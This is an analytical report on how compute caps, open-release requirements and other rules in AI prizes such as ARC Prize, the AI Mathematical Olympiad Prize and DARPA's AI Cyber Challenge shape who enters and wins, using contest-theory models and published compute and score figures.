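# Compute limits, open-release rules and entry barriers in AI prizes

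## What do the rules of an AI prize control?

An AI prize is a sum of money that a sponsor offers in advance for a stated result in artificial intelligence, such as a program that solves a certain kind of puzzle or repairs faulty software. Anyone who meets the entry conditions may compete, and the sponsor pays whoever reaches the result or comes closest. *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, distinguishes such "inducement" prizes from recognition prizes like the Nobel, which honour past achievements. Governments have offered prizes for science and technology since at least the eighteenth century. In one example from the briefing, Napoleon's government promised 12,000 francs, more than four years of a captain's pay, for a better way to preserve food for its armies, and paid out in 1809.

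A research grant provides money before the research produces a result, whereas a prize pays afterwards. Other experts usually review a grant proposal before it is funded, which the US National Academies describe as the general practice. According to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a prize funder pays only for success and does not need to estimate the cost of the research or choose the method. Challenge Works designs prizes, so it has an interest in this argument. Prizes also shift the financial risk from the funder to the entrants, who pay for their own work until the judging and mostly never get the money back. This is one reason why some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service treat prizes as a complement to grants and contracts rather than a replacement.

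*Prize competitions*, a guidance page from the US General Services Administration, says that one benefit of prizes is making it easier for more people to take part. This seems right for applying, since nobody needs a publication record to upload a program. But AI research can take a great deal of computing, which someone has to pay for before any prize money arrives, and the contest's rules largely determine who can afford to compete.

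### Three prizes

ARC Prize, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and the AI Cyber Challenge are capability prizes, which reward getting AI systems to do something they previously could not do, or could do only at higher cost.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, has run ARC Prize every year since 2024. Entrants write programs for tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. In one track of the 2026 contest, the program must work out the rule behind a visual puzzle. In another, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, it must learn to play unfamiliar games without instructions. The organisers set out to test the question "are new ideas needed for AGI?", as ARC Prize (2024) put it at the end of the first contest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can learn new things as broadly and efficiently as a person can.

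The trading firm XTX Markets created the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023 with a fund of $10 million. The prize is meant to produce a model that the public can share and that performs at gold-medal level on problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians. A series of progress prizes leads up to a $5 million grand prize for reaching that level.

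The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised it with ARPA-H, a sister agency for health. *SoK* (2026), a retrospective on the contest, explains that teams had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in real software without human help. The agencies wanted to protect the freely shared software that runs infrastructure such as hospitals, power plants and water systems, to use ARPA-H's examples.

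A safety prize, by contrast, pays for work that makes AI systems safer or shows where they are unsafe. The AI Cyber Challenge is close to a safety prize, but its goal was to use AI to secure ordinary software, so this report counts it as a capability prize.

### How a hidden-test contest runs

The organiser publishes practice problems and prepares a hidden test set of similar problems, which entrants never see and which decides their scores. Each entrant writes a program, trains it on the practice problems using whatever machines they have, and uploads it with any trained model it needs. The organiser's platform then runs the program on the hidden problems on a sealed-off computer, compares its answers with the correct ones and posts the score on a public ranking, the leaderboard. *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions* (Gibboni, 2021) describes this process for one contest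 platform. Kaggle, the Google-owned platform that hosts both ARC Prize and the mathematics prize, has a similar format. Entrants there submit a notebook of code, and Kaggle then replaces a sample of the test data with the real test set, according to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a chapter of Packt's handbook for Kaggle competitors.

The sealed computer has no internet connection because, according to Gibboni, a connected program could send the hidden problems or their answers to its author. Keeping the problems on the platform also stops entrants from answering them by hand, which a patient person can do when the test set is small.

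Even so, teams can learn something about the hidden problems from their scores. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, or about ten each. A team that sees a score after every attempt can keep the changes that raise it, and may end up with a program that suits those particular problems but does worse on others. Organisers therefore split the hidden problems, using one part for Kaggle's live leaderboard and another for the final ranking. In 2025, ARC Prize based the public standings during the contest on a "semi-private" set. It chose the winners using a private set, on which the organisers scored entries only once, after the contest closed.

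AI models trained on much of the internet pose a further difficulty, because any problem that was ever online may have been in their training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of leakage and points to the mathematics prize, whose organisers commissioned new problems. Most of the paper's authors work for Kaggle, so the claim in its title deserves some caution. Their affiliation does not affect the narrower point that a program cannot have memorised a problem nobody had yet published.

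The AI Cyber Challenge adapted the format to real software. For the final, its organisers planted 63 flaws in existing programs, and the teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, so the test was useful for more than ranking the entrants.

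### Four things a rule can fix

In this format, an organiser mainly decides how much computing an entry may use while the platform scores it, which existing models the entry may build on, what the winner must publish, and what help entrants receive.

A compute cap limits the hardware, running time or money an entry can use. Gibboni mentions sponsors who plan to use the winning program afterwards, and so want only solutions that finish within a certain number of hours on a machine with a certain amount of memory. ARC Prize's 2025 cap was about $50 worth of hardware time.

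In most prizes, the cap covers only evaluation compute, the computing an entry uses during scoring. It excludes development compute, which the team uses beforehand to train models, generate practice data and run experiments. Teams with more development compute can therefore have an advantage even when every entry is scored under the same limit. Gibboni acknowledges that in DrivenData's contests, identical machines at scoring put entrants on "comparatively more equal footing", although much of the computing cost lies in training. Published costs can also exclude development. The best entry of 2025 reached 24% on ARC Prize's puzzles at $0.20 a puzzle, which covers the cost of running the finished program but not of making it.

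The next decision concerns base models, the existing trained models that entrants adapt. Most teams start from one because few could train a capable language model from scratch. Without an internet connection, an entry cannot call OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which run on their makers' computers, so entrants have to include a model in the entry itself. ARC Prize (2026) gave a mid-contest award for work up to 30 June, and all three winners did so. One used a version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two used a version of Google's Gemma.

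Qwen and Gemma are open-weight models. Anyone can download their parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, but the training data and code may stay secret. A fully open model comes with all three. Without the data and code, people can run and modify a model, but they cannot recreate it from scratch or find out exactly what it was trained on. Open weights are often enough for a contest entry, but they are less useful to a researcher who wants to know why the model works or whether its training data included the test problems.

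Results also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In the runner-up's entry for the June award, the harness turned recent frames of the game into labelled pictures, prompted Gemma for a short plan and the next one to four moves, and updated a written memory about every ten steps. Tufa Labs, which came first, found that hand-made tools hurt its model's play, and credited its gains to the model's ability to read images and to better base models. One team's account is thin evidence, but if its experience is typical, a rule about base models may affect the ranking more than the size of the prize does.

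Organisers can also make publication a condition of payment, a rule called mandatory open release. The three prizes differ in what they require. ARC Prize requires code and methods under a permissive licence. For the first progress prize in mathematics, XTX Markets required the team's code, methodology, data and model parameters, which is closer to what others would need to reproduce the model. The condition covers only the team's own work, since a winner who had adapted an open-weight model could hardly publish training data that the model's maker had never released. The AI Cyber Challenge required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, whether or not they won a top prize.

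Prizes help entrants in several ways. The platform supplies the machine that runs the entries for scoring. ARC Prize also provides starter templates, working programs that entrants can copy and change, and two of the three June winners built on a template. The finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge received cloud credits (prepaid computing or prepaid calls to a commercial model) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others.

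### Who competes

A rule that inconveniences one contestant can exclude another, so it helps to sort contestants by what they can afford. A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general models. An outsider is an individual, a university group or a small company without a large computing budget of its own. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who took third place in the June award under his own name, and Numina, the French non-profit that won the first progress prize in mathematics, are both outsiders.

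NVIDIA belongs to neither group. It designs the processors on which much of the world's AI runs, and it does not lack money, engineers or hardware. It also trains its own models, but they are not the most capable general ones, so it is not a frontier laboratory in this sense. A team of its employees, NVARC, won ARC Prize's 2025 contest with the 24% entry, which was a victory for neither a little-known researcher nor a frontier laboratory. In this report, a "corporate team" is a contestant from a large company that is not a frontier laboratory.

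Real teams do not always fit into one category. Team Atlanta, which won $4 million in the AI Cyber Challenge, drew its members from three universities and from Samsung Research, part of a very large electronics company. Trail of Bits, the small New York business that came second, fits the definition of an outsider, though it had $50,000 in model credits from each of three frontier laboratories.

Frontier laboratories mostly supply credits or base models to these contests instead of competing in them. ARC Prize also tests their models outside the competition, with no prize at stake. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar games, at a cost of $26,000. The model used a standard harness that let it carry its own notes forward.

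### What the organiser wants

ARC Prize keeps such a model out because it has aims beyond getting the highest score. A sponsor who cared only about the score could drop the cap, connect the machines to the internet and let every laboratory enter its best model. The goals that ARC Prize lists for 2026 are to "increase the number of AI researchers exploring new ideas", to "open source progress towards AGI" and to "accelerate the discovery of AGI". Its stated mission includes "making cutting-edge solutions freely available to the entire research community". A high score that nobody else can study or build on does little for the first two goals, however much it does for the third.

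The other sponsors also wanted more than a ranking. XTX Markets' grand prize is for a model that the public can share, and DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that put their systems to work on software in critical infrastructure, because a repair tool can protect a hospital only if it is used outside the laboratory. Such aims can also exclude strong models. OpenAI's Astra, whose results ARC Prize itself describes as state of the art, is outside the contest because OpenAI would have to put it on a sealed Kaggle machine and let others share it under an open licence to compete for the money.

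## How can a rule change who enters and who wins?

A team deciding whether to enter a contest must weigh what it might win against what competing will cost. Economists have long studied this decision, often using lobbying as the example. In 1980 Gordon Tullock modelled lobbyists who spend money to win a political favour. Each lobbyist's chance of winning depends on how much they and their rivals spend. The same model can describe research teams competing for a prize.

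In a Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its rivals' effort (*Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, 2018). In the simplest version, the chance equals the player's share of total effort. It works like a raffle in which someone who buys 80 of the 100 tickets has an 80% chance of winning, and the losers get no refund.

### A laboratory against an outsider

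Suppose a frontier laboratory, L, and an outsider, O, compete for one prize. Effort covers whatever raises a player's chance, such as computing or staff time. Winning is worth V_L to the laboratory and V_O to the outsider, and a unit of effort costs them c_L and c_O. If their efforts are x_L and x_O, the laboratory's expected profit is

V_L × x_L / (x_L + x_O) − c_L × x_L

The laboratory does best by adding effort until one more unit costs exactly as much as it adds to the expected winnings. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives this condition, and the outsider has a matching one:

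V_L × x_O / (x_L + x_O)² = c_L

V_O × x_L / (x_L + x_O)² = c_O

When both conditions hold, neither player can gain by changing only its own effort, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that x_L / x_O equals V_L/c_L divided by V_O/c_O. The laboratory's chance of winning is therefore

(V_L/c_L) / (V_L/c_L + V_O/c_O)

A rule can change this chance by changing a player's value of winning or cost of effort. A cap instead stops players from choosing the efforts in the formula.

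Suppose winning is worth 100 to both players, and a unit of effort costs the laboratory 1 and the outsider 4, perhaps because the laboratory already owns the machines. The laboratory's effort is 16 and the outsider's is 4, so the laboratory wins 80% of the time. The outsider's expected winnings are 20 and it spends 16, so its expected profit is 4.

That profit excludes the cost of getting started, such as the weeks a team spends learning the task before it has a working program. If getting started costs 10, the outsider expects to lose 6 and does not enter. The laboratory can then win with a token entry, and the organiser gets almost no effort from anyone.

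Different rules give the following results, before any entry cost:

| Rule | Laboratory's effort | Outsider's effort | Total effort | Laboratory's chance | Outsider's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Cap of 9 on effort | 9 | 6 | 15 | 60% | 16 |
| Cap of 5 on effort | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 30 |
| Publishing costs a winning laboratory 70 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 13.6 | 55% | 21 |
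| Publishing costs a winning laboratory 90 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 29% | 51 |
| Credits halve the outsider's cost | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% | 11 |

With a cap of 5, both players would like to do more but stop at the limit, so each wins half the time. If both would have competed anyway, the cap cuts total effort from 20 to 10. But if entry costs 10, the outsider would not compete without a cap, so the cap raises total effort from almost nothing to 10. A cap of 9 also leaves the outsider enough profit to enter, and it keeps total effort higher than a cap of 5 does.

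Mandatory open release makes winning less valuable to a laboratory that could otherwise sell what it must give away. If publishing costs the laboratory 70 and the outsider nothing, the laboratory's chance of winning drops to about 55%, and its expected profit is only about 9. If entry also costs it 10, the laboratory will stay out, and the outsider will not have to compete against it.

Credits are the only rule in the table that raises total effort. They lower the outsider's cost of effort, so the outsider does more, and the laboratory responds by doing more too. The outsider's profit of 11 just covers the entry cost, but the sponsor pays about 22 for the credits on top of the prize.

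The results for caps assume that a cap covers all effort. If it covers only evaluation compute, and the score depends on earlier preparation, the players compete through preparation instead. At the original costs of 1 and 4, the laboratory's chance of winning returns to 80%. If preparation costs the outsider eight times as much as the laboratory, that chance rises to 89%, which is worse for the outsider than the original contest.

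### When a cap raises total effort

Any binding cap reduces total effort in this example. But Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a cap can increase total effort in an all-pay auction, a contest in which whoever makes the largest effort is certain to win and no one recovers their effort, win or lose. They suggest that this model also suits research and development contests.

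Their formulas apply to the same two players. A prize of 100 is worth up to 100 units of effort to the laboratory but only 25 to the outsider, so the outsider will never go above 25. The laboratory can easily match that, so in equilibrium the outsider makes no effort three-quarters of the time. This lets the laboratory work less hard, and its effort averages 12.5 units. It wins 87.5% of the time, and expected total effort is 15.6 units.

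With a cap of 9, the laboratory can no longer exert more effort than the outsider. Both exert the maximum effort, each wins half the time, and total effort rises to 18. In the Tullock contest, the same cap reduced total effort from 20 to 15. A cap's effect on total effort therefore depends partly on how reliably the larger effort wins. The all-pay auction may suit a contest in which everyone knows the method and more training reliably raises the score. If nobody knows what will work, more effort improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and the Tullock contest seems closer.

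For these players, only a narrow range of caps, from about 7.8 to 12.5, raises total effort. A cap between 12.5 and 25 changes neither the laboratory's chance of winning nor the expected total, and one below 7.8 reduces the total. Even within the narrow range, a cap of 12 raises the total to 24 but leaves the outsider an expected profit of only 2, too little to cover an entry cost of 10. The extra effort is also expensive, because much of it comes from the player with the higher costs. Che and Gale similarly warn that a cap can raise spending while making the overall outcome less efficient.

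With more entrants, a tighter cap can raise total effort. In an all-pay auction without a cap, only the two strongest players make an effort. Suppose three more outsiders could profitably spend up to 24, 23 and 22 units. Under a cap of 5, Che and Gale's condition gives an equilibrium in which the laboratory and three of the outsiders each spend the full 5 units. Total effort is then 20, compared with 15.6 without the cap, and each of the four wins a quarter of the time.

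The result also needs a cap that players cannot get around. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein made this objection in a comment, also called *Caps on Political Lobbying*, which uses the same two bidders but does not treat the limit as absolute. In their reply on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (2006) summarise the finding that a cap has no effect if it raises the cost of bidding smoothly instead of blocking bids above a certain level. Pastine and Pastine describe the equivalent in campaign finance, where a limit on direct donations changes neither the outcome nor the cost of lobbying if the politician does not care which policy wins and lobbyists have another, less efficient way to give. A limit on evaluation compute leaves a similar route open through development compute, and automatic scoring does not favour any entrant.

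Organisers also have to set a cap before they know who will enter. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002) found that a lower cap may raise spending for particular lobbyists but always lowers the expected total. So organisers have little reason to count on a cap to increase effort, despite Che and Gale's result. A better reason for a cap is to admit people who would otherwise stay out.

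### Keeping the strongest player out

An organiser might do better without a strong player who discourages the others. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) concluded that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may benefit from excluding those who value the prize most, because the rest will then compete harder.

For example, in an all-pay auction between the laboratory and two outsiders with limits of 25 and 24, total effort is 15.6. Without the laboratory, the total rises to 23.5, because the outsiders are almost equal and neither can relax. The argument applies only when at least two well-matched players remain. If only one outsider were left, excluding the laboratory would remove the competition.

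The result also depends heavily on the all-pay format. If the same three players compete in a Tullock contest, excluding the laboratory cuts total effort from about 22 to 12, because an outsider with some chance of beating the laboratory does not give up. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, notes another condition, that everyone knows what the prize is worth to everyone else. An outsider who did not know how strong the laboratory was might compete harder than the model predicts.

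A publication requirement can exclude laboratories without naming them. But it keeps out the companies with the most to lose from publishing, which may not be the ones that most discourage outsiders from entering.

### How many entrants are useful?

Some economists have gone further and argued for small fields in general. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled research tournaments and found that free entry is not the best policy, because each researcher makes less effort as the number of contestants grows. If two outsiders like the one above compete in a Tullock contest, each makes an effort of 6.25. If ten compete, each one's effort falls to 2.25 and expected profit is 1. With an entry cost of 10, at most three could enter without expecting a loss.

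*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) describes the model in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) as one of those in which the ideal number of competitors is two. It contrasts this advice with an older argument for large fields. A sponsor usually needs one excellent answer, whatever the quality of the average entry. If nobody knows which approach will work, each additional team is another chance of finding it, even if all the teams try a little less hard.

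Boudreau and colleagues tested both ideas on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes and software scores their answers. TopCoder split the hundreds of participants in each event into "rooms" of up to 20 direct competitors. Rooms working on the same problem differed in size, partly because some registrants did not show up, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms while accounting for participants' past ratings. They had 9,661 observations, each of one room working on one problem, covering 645 problems from 2001 to 2007.

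Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about five points, just under 2% of the typical average of 283. The best score was less affected than the others. Adding competitors improved the best score on problems that combined several areas of knowledge, which the researchers used as a measure of uncertainty.

One of the problems, which TopCoder classed as simple mathematics, was to calculate how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. Of the 264 submissions, 82% were correct. Another problem, about basketball tactics, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working answer. An organiser has little to gain from a larger field in a contest to solve problems like the card bridge.

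Strong and weak competitors also respond differently to more rivals, which the average doesn't show. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* suggests why: as more people enter, the best of the other entries is likely to be better, so a strong competitor may have to work harder to beat it. The same happens in the Tullock example if a second outsider with the same costs joins. The laboratory's effort rises from 16 to about 17, while the first outsider's falls from 4 to about 2.5. So opening a contest to more people may get more work out of the favourites, even if few of the newcomers have much chance of winning.

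The direction of these results is more useful for AI prizes than their size. Nearly all the TopCoder rooms had between 15 and 20 people, whereas ARC Prize had 1,455 teams in 2025, so the effect of adding a programmer to a room is a poor guide to the effect of adding a team to a prize that large. The TopCoder contests also lasted little more than an hour, so nobody had time to respond to stronger competition by training a larger model.

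### Solvers from other fields

Open entry can also attract people the sponsor would not have thought to ask. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website offering cash for solutions. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. The average award was about $30,000. Solutions came from 993 people, and the companies accepted answers to 49 of the problems.

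The researchers asked submitters to rate how far each problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it), and received 320 complete responses. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. In a statistical model that allowed for hours of work and familiarity with the problem, submitters from further outside the field did slightly better than specialists.

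This evidence is limited because the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, the sample contained just 39 winners, and the solvers judged the distance themselves. The companies had also posted problems that their own specialists had failed to solve, so the field's usual methods had probably already failed. Someone from another field would have less of an advantage on a problem that nobody had yet tried seriously.

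Winners reported an average of 112 hours of work, compared with 33 for the other submitters, so an unfamiliar perspective did not remove the need for effort. People were also less likely to submit a solution when a problem required a working demonstration, which might need laboratory equipment, than when it required only a written proposal. Jeppesen and Lakhani note that such problems may have been harder. But if equipment was the obstacle, a contest that requires expensive computing could deter the same kinds of people.

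ARC Prize asks whether AI needs new ideas. If AI does need them, there is a good case for admitting as many different people as possible. But if higher scores come mainly from more training data and computing power, a larger field will mostly produce weaker versions of the same entry.

### Where AI prizes differ from the models

Money alone cannot explain why people enter these contests. If 1,455 equal teams played a Tullock contest for a single prize of $1 million, each would expect a profit of about 47 cents. Real teams also compete for reputation, jobs or the pleasure of the problem. According to Boudreau and colleagues, only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests paid cash, and its managers saw little difference in performance between paid and unpaid contests. A prize can therefore attract far more entrants than the money alone would justify. Some outsiders will compete at a financial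 loss if they can afford it.

The example also assumes that winning is worth the same to everyone. A sum that would support an outsider for years may matter little to a frontier laboratory. If winning were worth only 20 to the laboratory, its chance of winning would fall to 44% despite its lower costs. Alternatively, the laboratory might value the publicity far more than the cash, and a publication rule would then affect its decision more than the size of the prize would.

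In Che and Gale's basic model, every unit of effort benefits the politician who receives it. But most effort in an AI contest produces programs that the sponsor will never use, and a thousand teams tuning the same base model may duplicate one another's work. Total effort is therefore a poor measure of success for a sponsor who wants one good system or a new idea. The economic models also leave out what entrants learn from one another, which a field experiment on disclosure during a contest examined.

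Taylor's tournament is designed for research whose results a court could not verify, so the sponsor promises to pay whoever does best. A hidden test set makes results much easier to verify, so a sponsor can instead pay for reaching a fixed standard, as XTX Markets does with its grand prize. Even a laboratory with no rivals would have to meet that standard to win, so the sponsor depends less on outsiders to make the laboratory work hard.

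## What does a compute cap equalise, and what does it leave unequal?

ARC Prize has capped evaluation compute in each of its contests, but not the compute that teams use beforehand. It also keeps a leaderboard outside the contest, without that cap, so its results show both what the cap equalises and how much it lowers performance.

In 2024, each entry had up to 12 hours to attempt 100 hidden puzzles on one P100, an older GPU (the type of processor that most AI models run on). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) valued this computing at $10. The next contest used a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and gave each entry four L4 GPUs, which the rules for *ARC Prize 2025* valued at about $50. The organisers called that double the computing of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a value about five times as high unless they were comparing processing power rather than price.

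Nguyen and Trinh, two entrants from Hanoi, report in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) that the puzzle contest kept the same limits in 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, the new contest on unfamiliar games, an entry must play 110 hidden games in nine hours on a single RTX PRO 6000, a newer and larger GPU, according to *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), which describes one of the entries.

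| Contest | Hardware | Time limit | Hidden tasks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | One P100 | 12 hours | 100 | 7.2 minutes |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Four L4s | 12 hours | 240 | 3 minutes |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Four L4s | 12 hours | 240 | 3 minutes |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 games | One RTX PRO 6000 | 9 hours | 110 | 4.9 minutes |

The compute allowance was worth about 10 cents a puzzle in 2024 and 21 cents in 2025. The three minutes allowed on four L4 GPUs amount to 12 GPU-minutes.

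### One machine for everyone

Every entrant gets the same machine for scoring, free of charge. Preparing an entry can also be cheap. ARC Prize's starter kit for the games runs on a laptop without a GPU, though the included program only picks random moves. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a more ambitious entry, developed on one consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory, a sixth of what a single L4 has.

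Without a cap, achieving a high score can cost more than many outsiders could pay. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports the highest verified score on the uncapped leaderboard in early February 2026, at $38.99 a puzzle. At that price, one run over 120 puzzles costs about $4,700, and ten runs, about the average number of entries per team in 2025, would cost about $47,000.

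The organiser has the same problem on a larger scale. If all 15,154 entries in 2025 had used their full $50, scoring them would have cost about $760,000. At $31 a puzzle, the price of one system that ARC Prize verified late that year, it would have cost about $113 million. An organiser could therefore hardly offer free scoring to all entrants without a cap. On the 2024 leaderboard that allowed up to $10,000 per entry, ARC Prize paid the model fees only when it verified high scores.

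The cap limits the compute used in each run but not a team's total. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 scored runs. If each lasted the full 12 hours, they used about 9,100 hours of L4 time, worth about $9,450 at ARC Prize's 2025 valuation. That is a useful amount of free computing for a team of two, and it is available without an application to any team with enough new versions to test.

A single machine still suits some methods better than others. On the four L4s, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, writes about 490 tokens (fragments of words) a second. Some puzzles have more than one grid, so an entry has roughly 340 to fill in, and the model can write about 62,000 tokens for each. Nguyen and Trinh found that this was enough for one long attempt at every grid, but not for a second attempt of the same length.

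*Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes a method that the compute limit ruled out. The team had a model write programs to solve each puzzle and wanted it to revise its own drafts. On ARC-AGI-2, revising drafts never beat writing more new programs. The team expected revision to become worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of programs per puzzle, and a model with 4 billion parameters could not write that many on four L4 GPUs in 12 hours. The contest results therefore don't show whether the method would have worked with more compute.

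### What teams spend before scoring

The ARChitects, a team of three who won in 2024 and came second in 2025, have disclosed much of what they used. One training run for their final 2025 model took 39 hours on eight H100s, or 312 GPU-hours. A scored entry gets 48 GPU-hours on L4s, which are much slower. The cloud company Lambda also lent the team sixteen H100s for the final two weeks. Running continuously, those would supply 5,376 GPU-hours, 112 times the scoring allowance even before accounting for their greater speed. Earlier in the contest, the team had eight A100s for about three weeks, which it used mostly to explore computer-generated practice data that the final entry did not use.

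The team reported that its scores rose most in the last two weeks, when it had the extra machines, and that it regretted not scaling up sooner. The effect of development compute is hard to isolate, because the team also found a better way of producing answers five days before the deadline. But it attributed the timing of that discovery to having a better-trained model to try it on. An outsider could have had the same idea without being able to train the model that made it work.

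NVIDIA's team had only two members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025* lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles, generated in several stages, and 3.2 million augmented ones (altered copies of existing puzzles). They used these to fine-tune (train further) a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Their code page gives the scale of the data but not the GPU-hours used to make it or train on it. NVIDIA's announcement presents the win as a breakthrough in economical reasoning, because such a small model outperformed "far larger, more expensive models". Both this claim and the figure of $0.20 a puzzle describe only the finished program.

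Other entrants also generate data in bulk. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles for a much smaller model (about 200 million parameters) designed for the same four L4 GPUs.

In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder puzzles, the organisers describe the contest as aimed at individual researchers and small teams. NVARC was certainly small. The gap between the winner and the rest nevertheless widened that year:

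| Place | 2024 | Score | 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | The ARChitects | 53.5% | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2nd | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | The ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3rd | alijs | 40% | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4th | William Wu | 37% | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5th | PoohAI | 37% | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% |

The fifth-placed entry's score was about 70% of the winner's in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Harder puzzles may explain part of the drop, and ten scores are not much evidence. Still, the drop is what one would expect if preparation had become more important while all entries were still scored on the same machine.

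But more preparation does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh wrote software that produced 95,993 practice puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules. They built the rules in about 56 hours on CPUs and checked that each behaved differently from the others. None of the models they trained on these puzzles beat the one they trained on 1,920 real puzzle records. Training on the real puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's released model from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better use of the four GPUs raised it to 33.06%.

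They could start from that model because NVARC had published it, so whatever NVIDIA spent on training also benefited a team in Hanoi a year later. The publication rule made this possible, not the cap. ARC Prize could not easily extend the cap to cover preparation, because it controls only the scoring machine and would have to rely on each team's own account of the computing it did elsewhere.

### Does the cap lower scores?

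In 2024, relaxing the cap seemed to make little difference. ARC Prize's second leaderboard allowed internet access and about 1,000 times as much compute as the contest did. Jeremy Berman had its best score, 53.6%, while MindsAI had the contest's best, 55.5%. MindsAI was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. Chollet and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that massive compute might not be necessary to beat the benchmark.

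The two leaderboards used different sets of 100 puzzles, so a two-point difference means little. The extra money was also of limited use, because it could buy many more attempts by a weak model, but no company yet sold a strong one. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% on the uncapped leaderboard and GPT-4o scored 5%.

Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that any search method scores higher with more compute. Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping those that worked on the examples. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a similar approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

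By the end of 2025, much better models were on sale, and the scores had diverged. The comparison is imperfect because only NVARC's score in the table below comes from the private set that decides the contest. The others come from the semi-private set, which has passed through the servers of the companies whose models ARC Prize tests.

| Date | System | Contest cap? | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
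|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC | Yes | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | No | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | No | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | No | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Land's system | No | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| November 2026 | Nguyen and Trinh's best entry | Yes | 56.7% | About $0.21 at most |

Poetiq's harness has Google's Gemini 3 Pro work on each answer repeatedly, using feedback on earlier attempts. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025*, the harness raised the model's score by 23 points and its cost almost fortyfold. Without the harness, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 31% at about four times NVARC's cost, so a good part of the gap came from the model itself, which no contest entry could use.

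A year later, Nguyen and Trinh scored slightly higher than Poetiq's system and GPT-5.2 Pro, using hardware no better than NVARC's. The contest's restrictions therefore seem to have put entrants about a year behind those two systems on this benchmark, though Land was already well ahead of both.

Their 56.7% may also overstate the entry's performance. They chose the best configuration after many runs on the same semi-private puzzles, and teams often score lower on the private set. In 2025 the ARChitects fell from 21.67% on the live leaderboard to 16.53% in the final ranking, and NVARC fell from 27.64% to 24.03%. Scores from repeated runs of an identical NVARC model also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. An entrant's paper cannot establish who won, and ARC Prize set 4 December 2026 as the date for announcing the results.

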